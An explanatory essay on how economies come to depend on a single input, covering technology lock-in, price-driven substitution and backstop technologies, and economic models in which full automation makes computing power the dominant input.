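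Arthur's second example supports David's view that switching costs can themselves come from earlier choices. If nobody has yet bought A, B needs about 90 in subsidies before it can compete. Once a hundred people have bought A, the next buyer would get 20 from it, and B needs about 510. Those subsidies would cover B's first 60 buyers, and B would then need about 110 more buyers to produce more total value than A would have. An owner with good reason to doubt that so many will come should not subsidise B. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that decision efficient, and they would be right about what to do next. But most of the 510 is needed only because B started late.

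David also argues that people usually repair a poor choice as it gets worse, and that the repairs hide the loss. His example is the "millennium bug", a flaw in old software that stored years as two digits and would have misread the year 2000. Firms spent heavily on correcting it, and the national accounts recorded the spending as productive investment, so in 1999 a gross inefficiency would have looked like a busy software industry.

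The critics had the stronger argument about QWERTY, because the trials cannot support the claim that the world lost a great deal by adopting the wrong keyboard. David is right that the theory does not depend on keyboards, but without the QWERTY example there is much less evidence that harmful lock-in is common. His advice to governments is more modest than his critics suggest. Rather than pick winners, he wants officials to keep a market from settling on one technology while people are still learning what the alternatives can do.

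### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more serious case than keyboards. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Rival designs used gas and graphite, or "heavy" water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

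Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy, which wanted compact reactors for submarines, chose light water, and spent heavily on developing it. When electricity companies began to order nuclear power stations, American manufacturers had years of experience with that design and little with any other. By the time rival designs were ready, light water was entrenched. France, which had built its own gas-cooled reactors, gave them up for light water at the end of the 1960s. In terms of Arthur's model, France was a buyer that naturally preferred B but switched because A had got too far ahead.

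One difference from Arthur's model is that its buyers are small and arrive at random, while the Navy was a single rich customer with a clear purpose. The accident was the mismatch between what suits a submarine and what suits a power station on land.

It is harder to show that light water was the worse choice. Cowan reports that people in the field considered it inferior. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post, goes further, saying that light water blocked designs that were both safer and more economical. But those designs never had as much money or operating experience, so their merits on a large scale are partly guesswork. Countries that persisted with other designs had mixed results. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran well and sold abroad, while Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Liebowitz and Margolis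 use the term "hypothetical path dependence" for arguments about what a neglected technology might have become, which nobody can prove or disprove. They apply it to the claim that electric cars would have surpassed petrol cars if engineers had worked on them since 1900.

Cowan answers this with a later model, from 1991, in which nobody knows at the start how good each technology is. Every trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about its merits. Buyers may then settle on one before they have tried the other often enough to learn that it is better. On this account, lock-in itself causes the ignorance about the abandoned design, so the lack of proof is not evidence against the theory, though it is not evidence for it either. The reactor case is strong evidence that a head start can decide which design dominates an industry, but only suggestive evidence that the industry was worse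 off as a result.

### Carbon lock-in

Arthur thought that the most common real case of lock-in differs from his models. People choose a technology for good reasons, but conditions change after users and equipment have adapted to it. His example was FORTRAN, a programming language that suited the computers of the 1950s and stayed in use long afterwards. This describes fossil fuels quite well, because societies can find it hard to leave coal and oil even if those fuels did not win by chance.

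Gregory Unruh, a management scholar, named this condition "carbon lock-in" in 2000. In Arthur's models, only the payoff to the next buyer holds a technology in place. Unruh looked at everything that grows up around a technology, including firms, public infrastructure, laws and habits. He called the whole a techno-institutional complex, in which each part makes the others more worthwhile.

American roads are one example. In 1956 Congress set aside taxes on motor fuel to build highways. New highways made it easier to live far from work, so people drove more, and the tax brought in more money for highways. Meanwhile, universities trained highway engineers, banks learned to lend on suburban houses and petrol stations, and voters came to see cheap petrol as normal. With so many people driving, there was little reason to run buses, so a family that wanted to give up its car would have had trouble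 getting around.

Electricity grew in a similar circle. Regulators let power companies earn a return on what they invested, which encouraged them to build bigger plants. Bigger plants lowered the price, customers bought more appliances, and the extra demand justified the next plant. In *The renewable energies technology surge*, Mathews (2012) treats carbon lock-in as a central feature of Perez's oil age that has lasted into the computer age. He gives technical standards and the inertia of installed equipment as much weight as vested interests and political obstruction. He also notes that the law protected electricity monopolies in many places, including parts of the United States, so a newcomer with a cheaper source of power might not have been allowed to sell it.

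Unruh's account explains why a subsidy for one part of the system may fail. A cheap electric car is little use without chargers, and a charging company has no customers until people own the cars. The account is less useful for judging how strong the lock-in is, because Unruh describes parts that support one another but does not measure how much each contributes. Almost any delay in changing fuels could therefore count as evidence for the theory. It is easiest to test when one part changes and the others do not, as when a government ends a monopoly or a new technology needs no new infrastructure.

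### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes developed a related idea, technological momentum, by studying large technical systems, especially electricity networks. A mature system has mass, in the form of machines, buildings, companies and trained people, and a direction, which comes from the goals of those who run it. In Hughes's view, society shapes a system most easily while it is young, and the system influences society more as it ages.

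One of his cases is petrol made from coal. Before the First World War the German chemical firm BASF learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at very high pressure, and during the war it built huge plants for making explosives. After the war, its experts in high-pressure chemistry needed new work. They turned to wood alcohol and then to making petrol from coal. The firm's successor, IG Farben, began selling this petrol in 1927. Oil prices then collapsed and the petrol could not compete, but the company had invested too much to stop easily. In December 1933 it signed a contract with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price.

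Momentum differs from Arthur's lock-in because the people inside a system look for new uses for what they know. Here they worked to free Germany from imported oil by tying motor fuel to coal. Their skills mattered more than any attachment to a particular input.

Hughes thought that momentum could be resisted. He pointed to the American car industry after 1973, when dearer petrol, imported small cars and new laws on pollution and fuel economy together pushed manufacturers towards smaller and more efficient vehicles. The cars still ran on oil, however. Using an input more efficiently may matter a good deal for an economy's dependence on it, but it does not end that dependence.

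### From a keyboard to a fuel

Arthur did not expect his result to hold for most ways of generating power. A keyboard costs no more to copy when more people use it, but fuels and sites usually get more expensive as demand for them grows. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because engineers use the best dam sites first. Jevons had made the same argument about coal seams. When returns diminish, rivals become more attractive as the leader grows, so Arthur expected sources of power to share the market in a fairly predictable way. They have largely done so. Light water reactors dominate nuclear power, but electricity companies kept building coal, gas and hydroelectric stations alongside them.

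Machines that use a fuel improve with experience, and their makers' costs fall with scale, so lock-in is more likely in engines than in fuels. Lock-in to an engine does not always mean lock-in to a fuel. Arthur suggested that petrol cars beat steam cars in America because of a small lead between 1896 and 1898, and that steam might have done as well with the same development. But steam cars burned petrol or paraffin in their boilers, so drivers would still have depended on oil if steam had won. Electric cars would not have tied drivers to oil in the same way, because power stations can run on many sources of energy.

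Electrical systems can be rigid in some parts and flexible in others. Voltages and plugs are hard to change, but a utility can switch from coal to wind without its customers having to replace their appliances. David describes a similar escape from lock-in in the early electrical industry, where engineers found a way to connect older direct-current systems to the new alternating-current networks, which Thomas Edison had not expected. Dependence on one fuel is hardest to end where the fuel goes directly into millions of separately owned machines, as it does in cars.

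An early lead has also mattered less for inputs than for standards. The British cotton industry switched from water wheels to steam even though wheels had the early lead. A mill owner gained little from other mills using wheels, and engine makers could gain experience in mines and ironworks as well as in cotton. Coal prevailed because British mines were rich and British wages were high, not by chance. Arthur's emphasis on small accidents applies much better to track gauges and cassettes than to a country's choice of main energy source.

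In one respect, a whole economy is more exposed to lock-in than a single product. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on an owner to break lock-in by paying people to switch and profiting later, as JVC and its parent Matsushita could with VHS. Nobody owns the alternative to oil, which consists of batteries, chargers, power lines, new habits and changed laws, and most of the gains would go to people other than whoever paid for the first of these. A government can pay, but voters who own cars may object.

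David thinks the costliest cases are probably those in which a technology has become embedded in activities throughout an economy. He concedes that these are also the hardest to assess, because without the technology nearly everything else would have been different too. Nobody can say what the United States would look like if it had never built around the car. It is fair to demand a documented example for keyboards, but that demand is close to impossible to meet for oil. Economists can still observe how quickly users switch when the price of the old input rises or a substitute gets cheaper.

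## The view that prices and substitution dissolve dependence

Many economists expect users to stop depending on an input once its price makes switching worthwhile, however the economy came to rely on it. When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, so users economise, switch to something else where they can, and pay more to anyone who finds new supplies. The high price also rewards inventors who work out how to use less of the input or replace it.

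The American economist Julian Simon took the argument furthest. In *Resources and Population* (1996), he wrote that growing populations and incomes raise the prices of natural resources, which leads people to look for new supplies and substitutes. Most of these people fail, he argued, but a few succeed, and their discoveries leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened.

Known reserves of iron ore have grown even as companies mined them. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank, the world had 19 billion tons in reserves in 1950, mined 37.6 billion tons over the next fifty years, and had 140 billion tons in reserves in 2000. Reserves are the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so the total grows when they search harder or mine more cheaply.

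Simon went further in the Cato Institute's *Natural Resources Aren't Finite*. He argued that people want copper for the services it provides, and that nobody can count those services because engineers keep finding ways to use less copper or to do the same job with another material. He refused to concede even that there were "only, say, seven billion years of energy left". His claim that resources aren't finite is doubtful, since a quantity that nobody can count may still have a limit, but his case requires only that substitutes arrive before the limit matters.

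In 1980 Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals chosen by Ehrlich would be cheaper in 1990, after inflation. They staked $200 on each metal. All five fell in price, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. Simon was partly lucky in the decade he bet on. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) found in *Luck or Skill* that Ehrlich would have won most such bets between 1900 and 2007. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, which measures prices in hours of work, finds that Simon would have won 54.2 per cent of the time.

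The long-run record supports Simon better than the bet does. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie shows that the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, yet the prices of the five metals have changed little since then. This is good evidence that supply can keep up with demand over a century, but it is little guide to what happens when supply stops suddenly.

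### Why the first months are the hardest

Suppose a firm owns 100 boilers that each burn 10 tons of fuel a year, and the price of fuel doubles. A more expensive type of boiler burns only 6 tons. It was not worth buying before, but the firm now chooses it whenever an old boiler wears out. If 5 per cent of the remaining old boilers wear out each year, the firm's fuel use is 2 per cent lower after one year, 16 per cent lower after ten, 31 per cent lower after thirty and eventually 40 per cent lower.

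In what economists call a putty-clay model, firms can choose how much fuel a new machine will use, but they can't change it once the machine is built. Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks (2019), in *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand*, showed that if firms can change their technology only in the long run, energy demand must respond less to prices in the short run than in the long run. In their model, the speed of adjustment depends on how fast equipment wears out. Real firms can adjust somewhat faster by running old machines less or scrapping them early. Even so, according to *Nonrenewable Resource Allocation under Intertemporally Dependent Demand*, economists often argued that users were still adjusting to the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 several years later.

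The putty-clay model also accounts for two facts about energy use. Within a country, use hardly changes when the price moves from year to year, but it differs greatly between countries with different prices. *Models of Energy Use* (Kehoe and Atkeson 1997) compares the putty-clay model with another that also fits both facts. In the other model, firms need machines and energy together even in the long run, so expensive energy means fewer machines, and a tax that doubles the price of energy eventually cuts output by 33 per cent. In the putty-clay model, firms eventually switch to machines that use less energy, and the same tax cuts output by only 5.3 per cent. The optimists need something like the putty-clay model to be right, but these facts cannot show which model is right because both fit them.

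### Turning invention towards the scarce input

The firm in the example chose between two existing boilers, but a high price can also lead someone to invent a third. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on ways to save or replace an input that has become scarce, or to use one that has become plentiful.

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* distinguishes two forces that influence which inputs inventors focus on. The price effect draws them to the scarce input, because saving an expensive input is worth more. The market size effect draws them to the plentiful input, because more people will buy an invention that works with it. The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs determines which force is stronger. If it is below one, spending on the scarce input rises and inventors work on saving it, while if it is above one, spending shifts to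 the plentiful input and inventors work on technologies that use it.

Energy as a whole seems to be in the first group. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, found that the cost share of fossil fuel in the United States had closely followed its price since 1949, which implies an elasticity near zero from year to year. They built a model in which more research on saving fuel means less research on saving labour and capital. When fuel is 5 per cent of costs, using 1 per cent less of it cuts costs by only 0.05 per cent, so few researchers work on saving it. If fuel rose to half of all costs, the same saving would be worth ten times as much. Researchers therefore shift towards saving fuel as it gets more expensive, until its share stops rising.

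Hassler and colleagues estimate that long-run share at about 7 per cent, with consumption still growing by about 1.9 per cent a year. Without the shift in research, the share would approach 100 per cent. Their main evidence for the shift is that energy-saving invention in the United States rose sharply after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

This is more reassuring about growth than about dependence, because the economy in their model still uses fossil fuel, which users find very hard to replace at short notice. A related world model in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) produces fairly stable long-run cost shares but highly volatile prices.

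Choosing between fuels is different from using less fuel, because two sources of energy can often do the same job. The market size effect may strengthen the leading fuel, because inventors improve the one most people already use and so make it more attractive still, much as in Arthur's queue of buyers. *The environment and directed technical change* (Acemoglu et al., 2012) models an economy that can use "clean" or "dirty" inputs. If the two are close enough substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can turn invention towards the clean one, but delay makes the later transition longer and slower. If the dirty input comes from a resource that is running out, its scarcity helps the switch even without policy. Price alone may therefore end dependence on a fuel that is becoming scarce, but it gives inventors much less reason to leave one that is still plentiful.

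### Nordhaus's backstop

Simon was content not to know which substitute would arrive, but the economist William Nordhaus tried to work it out during the oil embargo of 1973–74, when Arab producers cut exports. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973), he introduced the idea of a backstop technology, a set of processes that can meet demand from a virtually unlimited resource, though perhaps at a high cost. He estimated that the oil then worth extracting would keep cars running for perhaps seventy years, and that breeder reactors, which make new nuclear fuel as they run, could power electric cars for about 100 million years.

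In his simplest example, electricity can come from oil, which costs nothing to pump but will run out, or from nuclear power, which never runs out. Suppose nuclear electricity costs 10 cents a unit and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Nobody will pay more than 10 cents for electricity from oil, so the price reaches 10 cents on the day the oil runs out. Before then, owners can sell their oil and earn interest on the money, or wait for a better price. Some will sell and others wait only if the price rises at the rate of interest. Electricity therefore costs about 1 cent today if the oil will last 23 years, and about a tenth of a cent if it will last 46 years.

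The backstop therefore caps the price, and the economy moves to the backstop gradually. Nordhaus used the same logic to calculate the cheapest way of meeting the non-communist world's energy needs. He found that scarcity justified adding only about 18 cents to the price of a barrel of Middle Eastern oil in 1970, when crude sold for $2.38 in western Europe. He attributed most of the gap between the market price and his calculated price to what producing countries charged. On his schedule, the United States would import oil and gas for several decades, then turn to shale oil and liquefied coal, and run entirely on breeder reactors by 2120.

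Nordhaus left out solar power because he thought the equipment cost perhaps a hundred times as much as a conventional plant. Solar panels have since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while breeder reactors are still rare. He was wrong about the substitute, but this does little to weaken the general argument, since a substitute can limit the price even if nobody knows in advance what it will be. The claim that the transition will be smooth is harder to defend, because Nordhaus assumed that everyone foresaw demand, technology and government policy perfectly, and he warned that his results were of little help in managing a sudden shortage.

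### What a small cut should cost

An economy loses output while its users adjust. Hulten's theorem gives the optimists a reason to expect that loss to be small. In words, the proportional change in output equals the input's share of sales times the proportional change in its supply or productivity:

ΔY / Y ≈ s × ΔX / X

Here Y is total output, X is the supply of the input or the productivity of the industry that makes it, and s is sales of the input divided by total output. If oil sales equal 5 per cent of total output and the supply of oil falls by 10 per cent, total output falls by 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 10).

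If an economy produces output worth 1,000 and spends 50 on oil, it loses oil worth 5 when supply falls by a tenth. In a competitive market, the price reflects the value of the last barrel bought, so the uses that people give up first are worth roughly what they paid, and the economy loses about 5. This estimate doesn't depend on how easily users can replace oil or how long the supply chains that use it are. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, calls the simplicity of this answer deceptive.

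The theorem assumes that producers take prices as given. Taxes, monopoly or trouble borrowing can make an input worth more to one user than to another, and then the loss depends on which users go without it. The theorem also assumes that production adjusts smoothly, but a firm that cannot cover its fixed costs closes altogether. Hours of work must stay the same for the theorem to give the change in GDP and not just in productivity, as EconomicDynamics explains. The change must also be small, because spending on an essential input such as electricity rises as a share of GDP after a large cut in supply. Economists who estimated in 2022 what Germany would lose without Russian gas had to correct for this.

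### Risks that prices leave out

The theorem, like the rest of the optimists' case, depends on prices reflecting what an input is worth. Nordhaus doubted that energy prices did. An efficient price for oil in 1973 would have required a market in oil for delivery in 2000, and insurance against events such as the failure of breeder reactors or a crisis in the Middle East. With such insurance, a buyer could have paid for a barrel to be delivered in January 1984 only if nobody had built the trans-Alaska pipeline. Nordhaus knew of no such insurance market. Oil futures are common today, but traders deal mostly in contracts for delivery within the next few months or years.

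Without these markets, an input's price may give little warning of later increases. Nordhaus calculated that if scarcity initially accounts for 5 per cent of a resource's price, extraction costs stay constant and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the price rises by 8 per cent in the first decade, 19 per cent in the second, 41 per cent in the third and 76 per cent in the fourth. A firm that bought long-lived machines based on the first decade's prices would face much higher prices than it expected by the fourth. These increases occur even when the market works properly. Investors who look only a year or two ahead may leave scarcity out of the price entirely, and their mistake will not be apparent for a while.

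The risk of a sudden cut-off is a separate problem, because the price of a barrel delivered today need not include the chance that none will come next year. One reply is that a firm has reason to protect itself whatever the price. If a factory faces a 1 in 20 chance each year of a stoppage costing £10 million, it should be willing to pay up to £500,000 a year for a fuel store or a second type of burner, but it has to act early. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) gives the example of a data-centre operator, which chooses its site, power connections and cooling before it knows how scarce water will be. Its past investment determines what it can do in a shortage.

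Governments can weaken the motive to prepare for shortages. A trader who stores oil through quiet years makes money by selling it at a high price in a crisis, which is when voters most want the price held down. American price controls held "old" oil, from existing wells, at $5.25 a barrel in December 1973, when the posted price of Persian Gulf crude was about to reach $11.65. Anyone who expects such controls will store less. Firms that expect a government rescue, or that would go bankrupt before bearing the whole loss, also have less reason to prepare.

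Even a careful firm ignores part of the benefit of its own precautions. Suppose a parts maker could install a second source of power for £1 million a year. It expects to save £800,000 a year in lost production, and its customers would save another £500,000 because their assembly lines would stop less often. The total saving of £1.3 million exceeds the cost, but the parts maker's own share does not, so it does not invest. Economists call the customers' saving an externality, an effect on others that a decision-maker does not take into account. If thousands of firms make the same calculation, the economy ends up more dependent on one input than its firms would choose if they could decide together.

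The optimists can answer that customers will pay for reliability. The parts maker could charge £250,000 for guaranteed delivery, and both sides would gain. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect somebody to arrange this, just as they expect somebody to arrange the adoption of a better technology. Such contracts should work well when a few large customers know which supplier they depend on, but they work less well further down the chain, where a carmaker may never have heard of the firm that makes a component for its supplier's supplier.

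Some indirect evidence suggests that suppliers are paid less than they are worth to their customers. Baqaee reports that when Belgian manufacturers lost 1 per cent of their suppliers, their unit costs rose by around 0.3 per cent. Under perfect competition the rise would be zero, because each supplier would charge exactly what its customers would lose without it. EconomicDynamics adds that where firms have fixed costs, one firm's failure can cause some of its customers and suppliers to fail too, and the market outcome then need not be efficient. The Belgian figure covers the ordinary loss of suppliers, not a fuel shortage, so it supports the existence of an externality but does not show how large it would be in a crisis.

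Public storage is a cheaper answer to both problems than giving up imports. Nordhaus estimated that free trade in energy would save the United States $16 billion a year over twenty years compared with self-sufficiency, and that half of this would pay for storing four years of imports at $6 a barrel. His storage estimate is about right for the 1970s, when he projected imports of 3.1 billion barrels a year. The oil would cost about $74 billion, and interest at 10 per cent would be $7.4 billion a year, before the cost of tanks. But he expected imports to more than double in the 1980s, and the interest on four years' supply would then have used up the whole gain from trade. Even then, six months' supply would have cost only about $2 billion a year.

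Countries can guard against oil shortages by holding reserves, because oil keeps for years. Few countries can store even a week's electricity, so protection against power shortages has to come mainly from spare power stations and extra lines, which cost money even though they stand idle most of the time.

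## The view that full automation leaves computing power as the one input

If computing power could replace people in every kind of work, an economy could grow by adding computing power alone, and nearly everything it produced would come to depend on it. Economists who expect prices to end dependence on an input assume that users will find a substitute, but in this case substitution could create dependence.

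In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models this case under two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually know how to do every kind of work with computers, using a finite amount of computing power. Restrepo calls this knowledge artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is that the supply of computing power will keep growing without limit.

For each kind of work, the model adds together what people and computers do:

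work done = labour + computing power ÷ α

Here α is the number of units of computing power it takes to replace one worker. For many jobs α is infinite today, because nobody knows how to make a computer do them. Restrepo assumes that it will become finite for every job, though it may still be very large. Restrepo accepts that some patients want a human therapist, but argues that a system with enough computing power, available at any hour and expert in every method, could make up for the missing human touch.

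### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount or price of that work also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding and housing people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples, and thinks academic economics may be one too.

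In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If only people did one bottleneck task, their fixed number would stop its output from growing while computers expanded everything else. The task would become more and more valuable until it was worth automating, however much computing power that took. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to automate, so people may remain the only ones doing some of it.

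This view seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which suggests that people and computers should each specialise in what they do relatively well. Restrepo replies that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one ends up making both goods, because the smaller one cannot supply enough of its own speciality.

### Two tasks and a hundred workers

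Suppose a house takes one unit of design and one unit of construction, and a worker can do one unit of either in a year. With 100 workers and no computers, 50 design and 50 build, and they finish 50 houses a year.

Now suppose that computers can do a unit of design with 1 unit of computing power, and can run robots that do a unit of construction with 4. Once there are more than 100 units of computing power, all the workers build, because each saves 4 units by building and only 1 by designing. Together the workers save 400 units, and each house takes 5, so the number of houses is (computing power + 400) ÷ 5.

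| Computing power | Houses a year | Workers' pay, in houses | Computing power's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 600 | 200 | 80 | 60 per cent |
| 9,600 | 2,000 | 80 | 96 per cent |
| 99,600 | 20,000 | 80 | 99.6 per cent |

Output is linear in computing power, since every 5 extra units add one house, however many already exist. Adding more of one input usually brings smaller gains each time because the others stay fixed. Here computing power can expand design and construction together, so nothing stays fixed.

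A worker earns 0.8 of a house a year, the value of the 4 units of computing power that the worker saves. That is more than the half a house each worker earned before, but the wage never rises again. Restrepo shows that under his assumptions workers as a group always earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because otherwise some of them would go back to producing in the old way. This argument fails if production also needs another scarce resource, such as land, because people working in the old way would have to compete with the machines for it.

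Output grows without limit while workers' pay does not, so computing power's share of income approaches 100% in the long run. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of computing power, a prospect some writers call the "intelligence curse".

Restrepo's figures suggest that the economy is a long way from this limit. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and a 2023 estimate puts the total for all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the world's computers, which would have to double their total 16 to 23 times to match them. Between 1980 and 2007 that total doubled about ten times. This comparison may overstate how far away the limit is, because a computer might need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

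The path to full automation depends on whether computing power or know-how is scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need least of it, and its price falls steadily as the supply grows. If know-how is scarce, each breakthrough suddenly creates a new use for computing power, and the price can jump. If computers also do scientific research, output grows faster than computing power, because inventions make each unit more productive. But long-run growth still comes entirely from adding computing power.

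### What the one input is made of

For physical work, Restrepo treats the input as a bundle of computing power and energy. That is reasonable for a long-run model, but it makes the "one input" at least two. If chips and electricity cannot replace each other, extra chips are useless without extra power. The same difficulty arises with Perez's "oil or electricity".

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question the assumption that production needs only labour and computing power. They point out that minerals such as rare earths might limit growth even if computers could do all the work, and that Restrepo's result would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

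The one input might be something other than computing power. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do all work but production also needs a resource in fixed supply. If machines cannot easily replace that resource, it eventually limits output, and its share of income, rather than computing power's, approaches 100 percent.

Trammell and Korinek think this unlikely to happen soon, because natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground. The sunlight comparison is the better argument, because one would expect any essential input that is still plentiful, like the coal in Allen's weaving mill, to earn a small share of income.

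Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. Microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. The chips most used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If performance per dollar stops improving, more computing power will require proportionately more spending, and firms may find people cheaper for many tasks.

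Better software can make up for some of this. Thompson and colleagues report that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. They also cited the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI had scored 16 per cent, as a sign that some tasks might need vastly more computing power. That evidence is now out of date, because later systems have scored far higher.

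Restrepo's result concerns the limit that an economy approaches over time, and he does not discuss sudden shortages. In the house-building example, losing half of 9,600 units of computing power would cut output by 48 per cent, from 2,000 houses to 1,040. Hulten's theorem predicts the same fall from computing power's 96 per cent share of costs, so here, unusually, the cost share is a good guide to a large loss. But the calculation assumes that the remaining chips and robots move at once to wherever they are most useful. The model therefore describes an extreme dependence without showing whether a brief or modest interruption would do great damage.

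### Why plentiful computers earn so little

Computing power has been growing more plentiful for decades. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could get in the 1970s, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

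Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the share of income American businesses pay for the use of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but has fallen to 3.0 per cent since 2000. Firms bought far more computing power, but its price fell so fast that they spent a smaller share of their income on it. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, an input's share of income falls in this way as the input becomes plentiful.

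Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, explain this with weak links, which are tasks that limit total output however plentiful everything else is. They assume the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Most estimates of how easily machines as a whole replace workers fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, because firms that replace workers can also change which tasks they automate.

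In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of income that goes to capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) falls when machines get better at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheap. It rises when machines take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, while capital's share rose from 35 to 42 per cent. If machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks after 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero and at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity would have been lost.

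Jones and Tonetti call the measurement behind these estimates "heroic". They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The falling income share of computers is firmer evidence because it comes from official statistics.

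Weak links need not keep capital's share of income down in future. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they collect data. It finds that capital's share can rise even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other, because the spread of automation to new tasks can outweigh the falling cost of those already automated.

### What infinite software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and the others did not change. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, GDP is multiplied by

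(1 ÷ (1 − s)) to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ)

Software is about 2 per cent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs is 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent, the figure Jones usually quotes. With the preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain is only 0.9 per cent.

The same formula gives the gain from automating all cognitive work, whose share of GDP Jones and Tonetti estimate at a third. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by about 19 per cent. (Jones and Tonetti give 18, but Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports 19 from the published version of Jones's essay.) At 0.5, GDP rises by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it more than triples. At 1 there are no weak links, and the gain is infinite.

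The formula also leaves out what the replaced workers do next. In the house-building example, if computers could design but not build, the designers would become builders and output would double from 50 houses to 100. If everyone who now does cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 79 per cent instead of 19. Few accountants would make good electricians, so the true figure is probably between the two. It would still be a one-off gain, unlike the endless growth in Restrepo's model.

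### Three endings and two speeds

Jones and Tonetti then let automation continue, with machines taking over research as well as production. They don't claim to know whether machines will ever do everything, so they simulate three possibilities.

| Tasks that people still do | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, after some date | Rises to 100 per cent | Explodes |
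| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36 per cent | Speeds up, and may explode |
| 3 per cent, permanently | Falls to zero | Slows to about 0.5 per cent a year |

They run each possibility at two speeds of machine improvement. At the slower speed, machines improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and in 2060 income per person is 13 per cent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed constant. The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so for decades no one could tell from growth figures which path the economy was on.

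At the faster speed, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income is impossible, so this result is best read as a sign that some limit outside the model would come into play. Even the starting growth rate is too high, since American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist. Jones and Tonetti describe the two speeds as extremes.

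The results are preliminary and have already changed. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth reaching 13 per cent in the fast version. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from the blog Bayesian Investor, dates that figure to 2040 but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by then, arguing that general-purpose AI will remove weak links much sooner.

### Whether an essential task will be left

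Both models allow for tasks that are poor substitutes for each other, although computing power earns nearly everything in one and very little in the other. In the house-building example, no amount of design can replace construction, yet computing power still ends up with 99.6 per cent of income. Jones and Tonetti also find that people's share of income vanishes when machines can do every task, but in their model the income goes to capital in general, not just computing power.

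They make different assumptions about whether computers can do every essential task with a finite amount of computing power. If computers could never build houses, output would stop at 100 houses a year, however cheap design became. Extra computing power would be worth nothing, and the builders would earn everything. If computers can build houses, even at 400 units of computing power per house instead of 4, Restrepo's result eventually follows.

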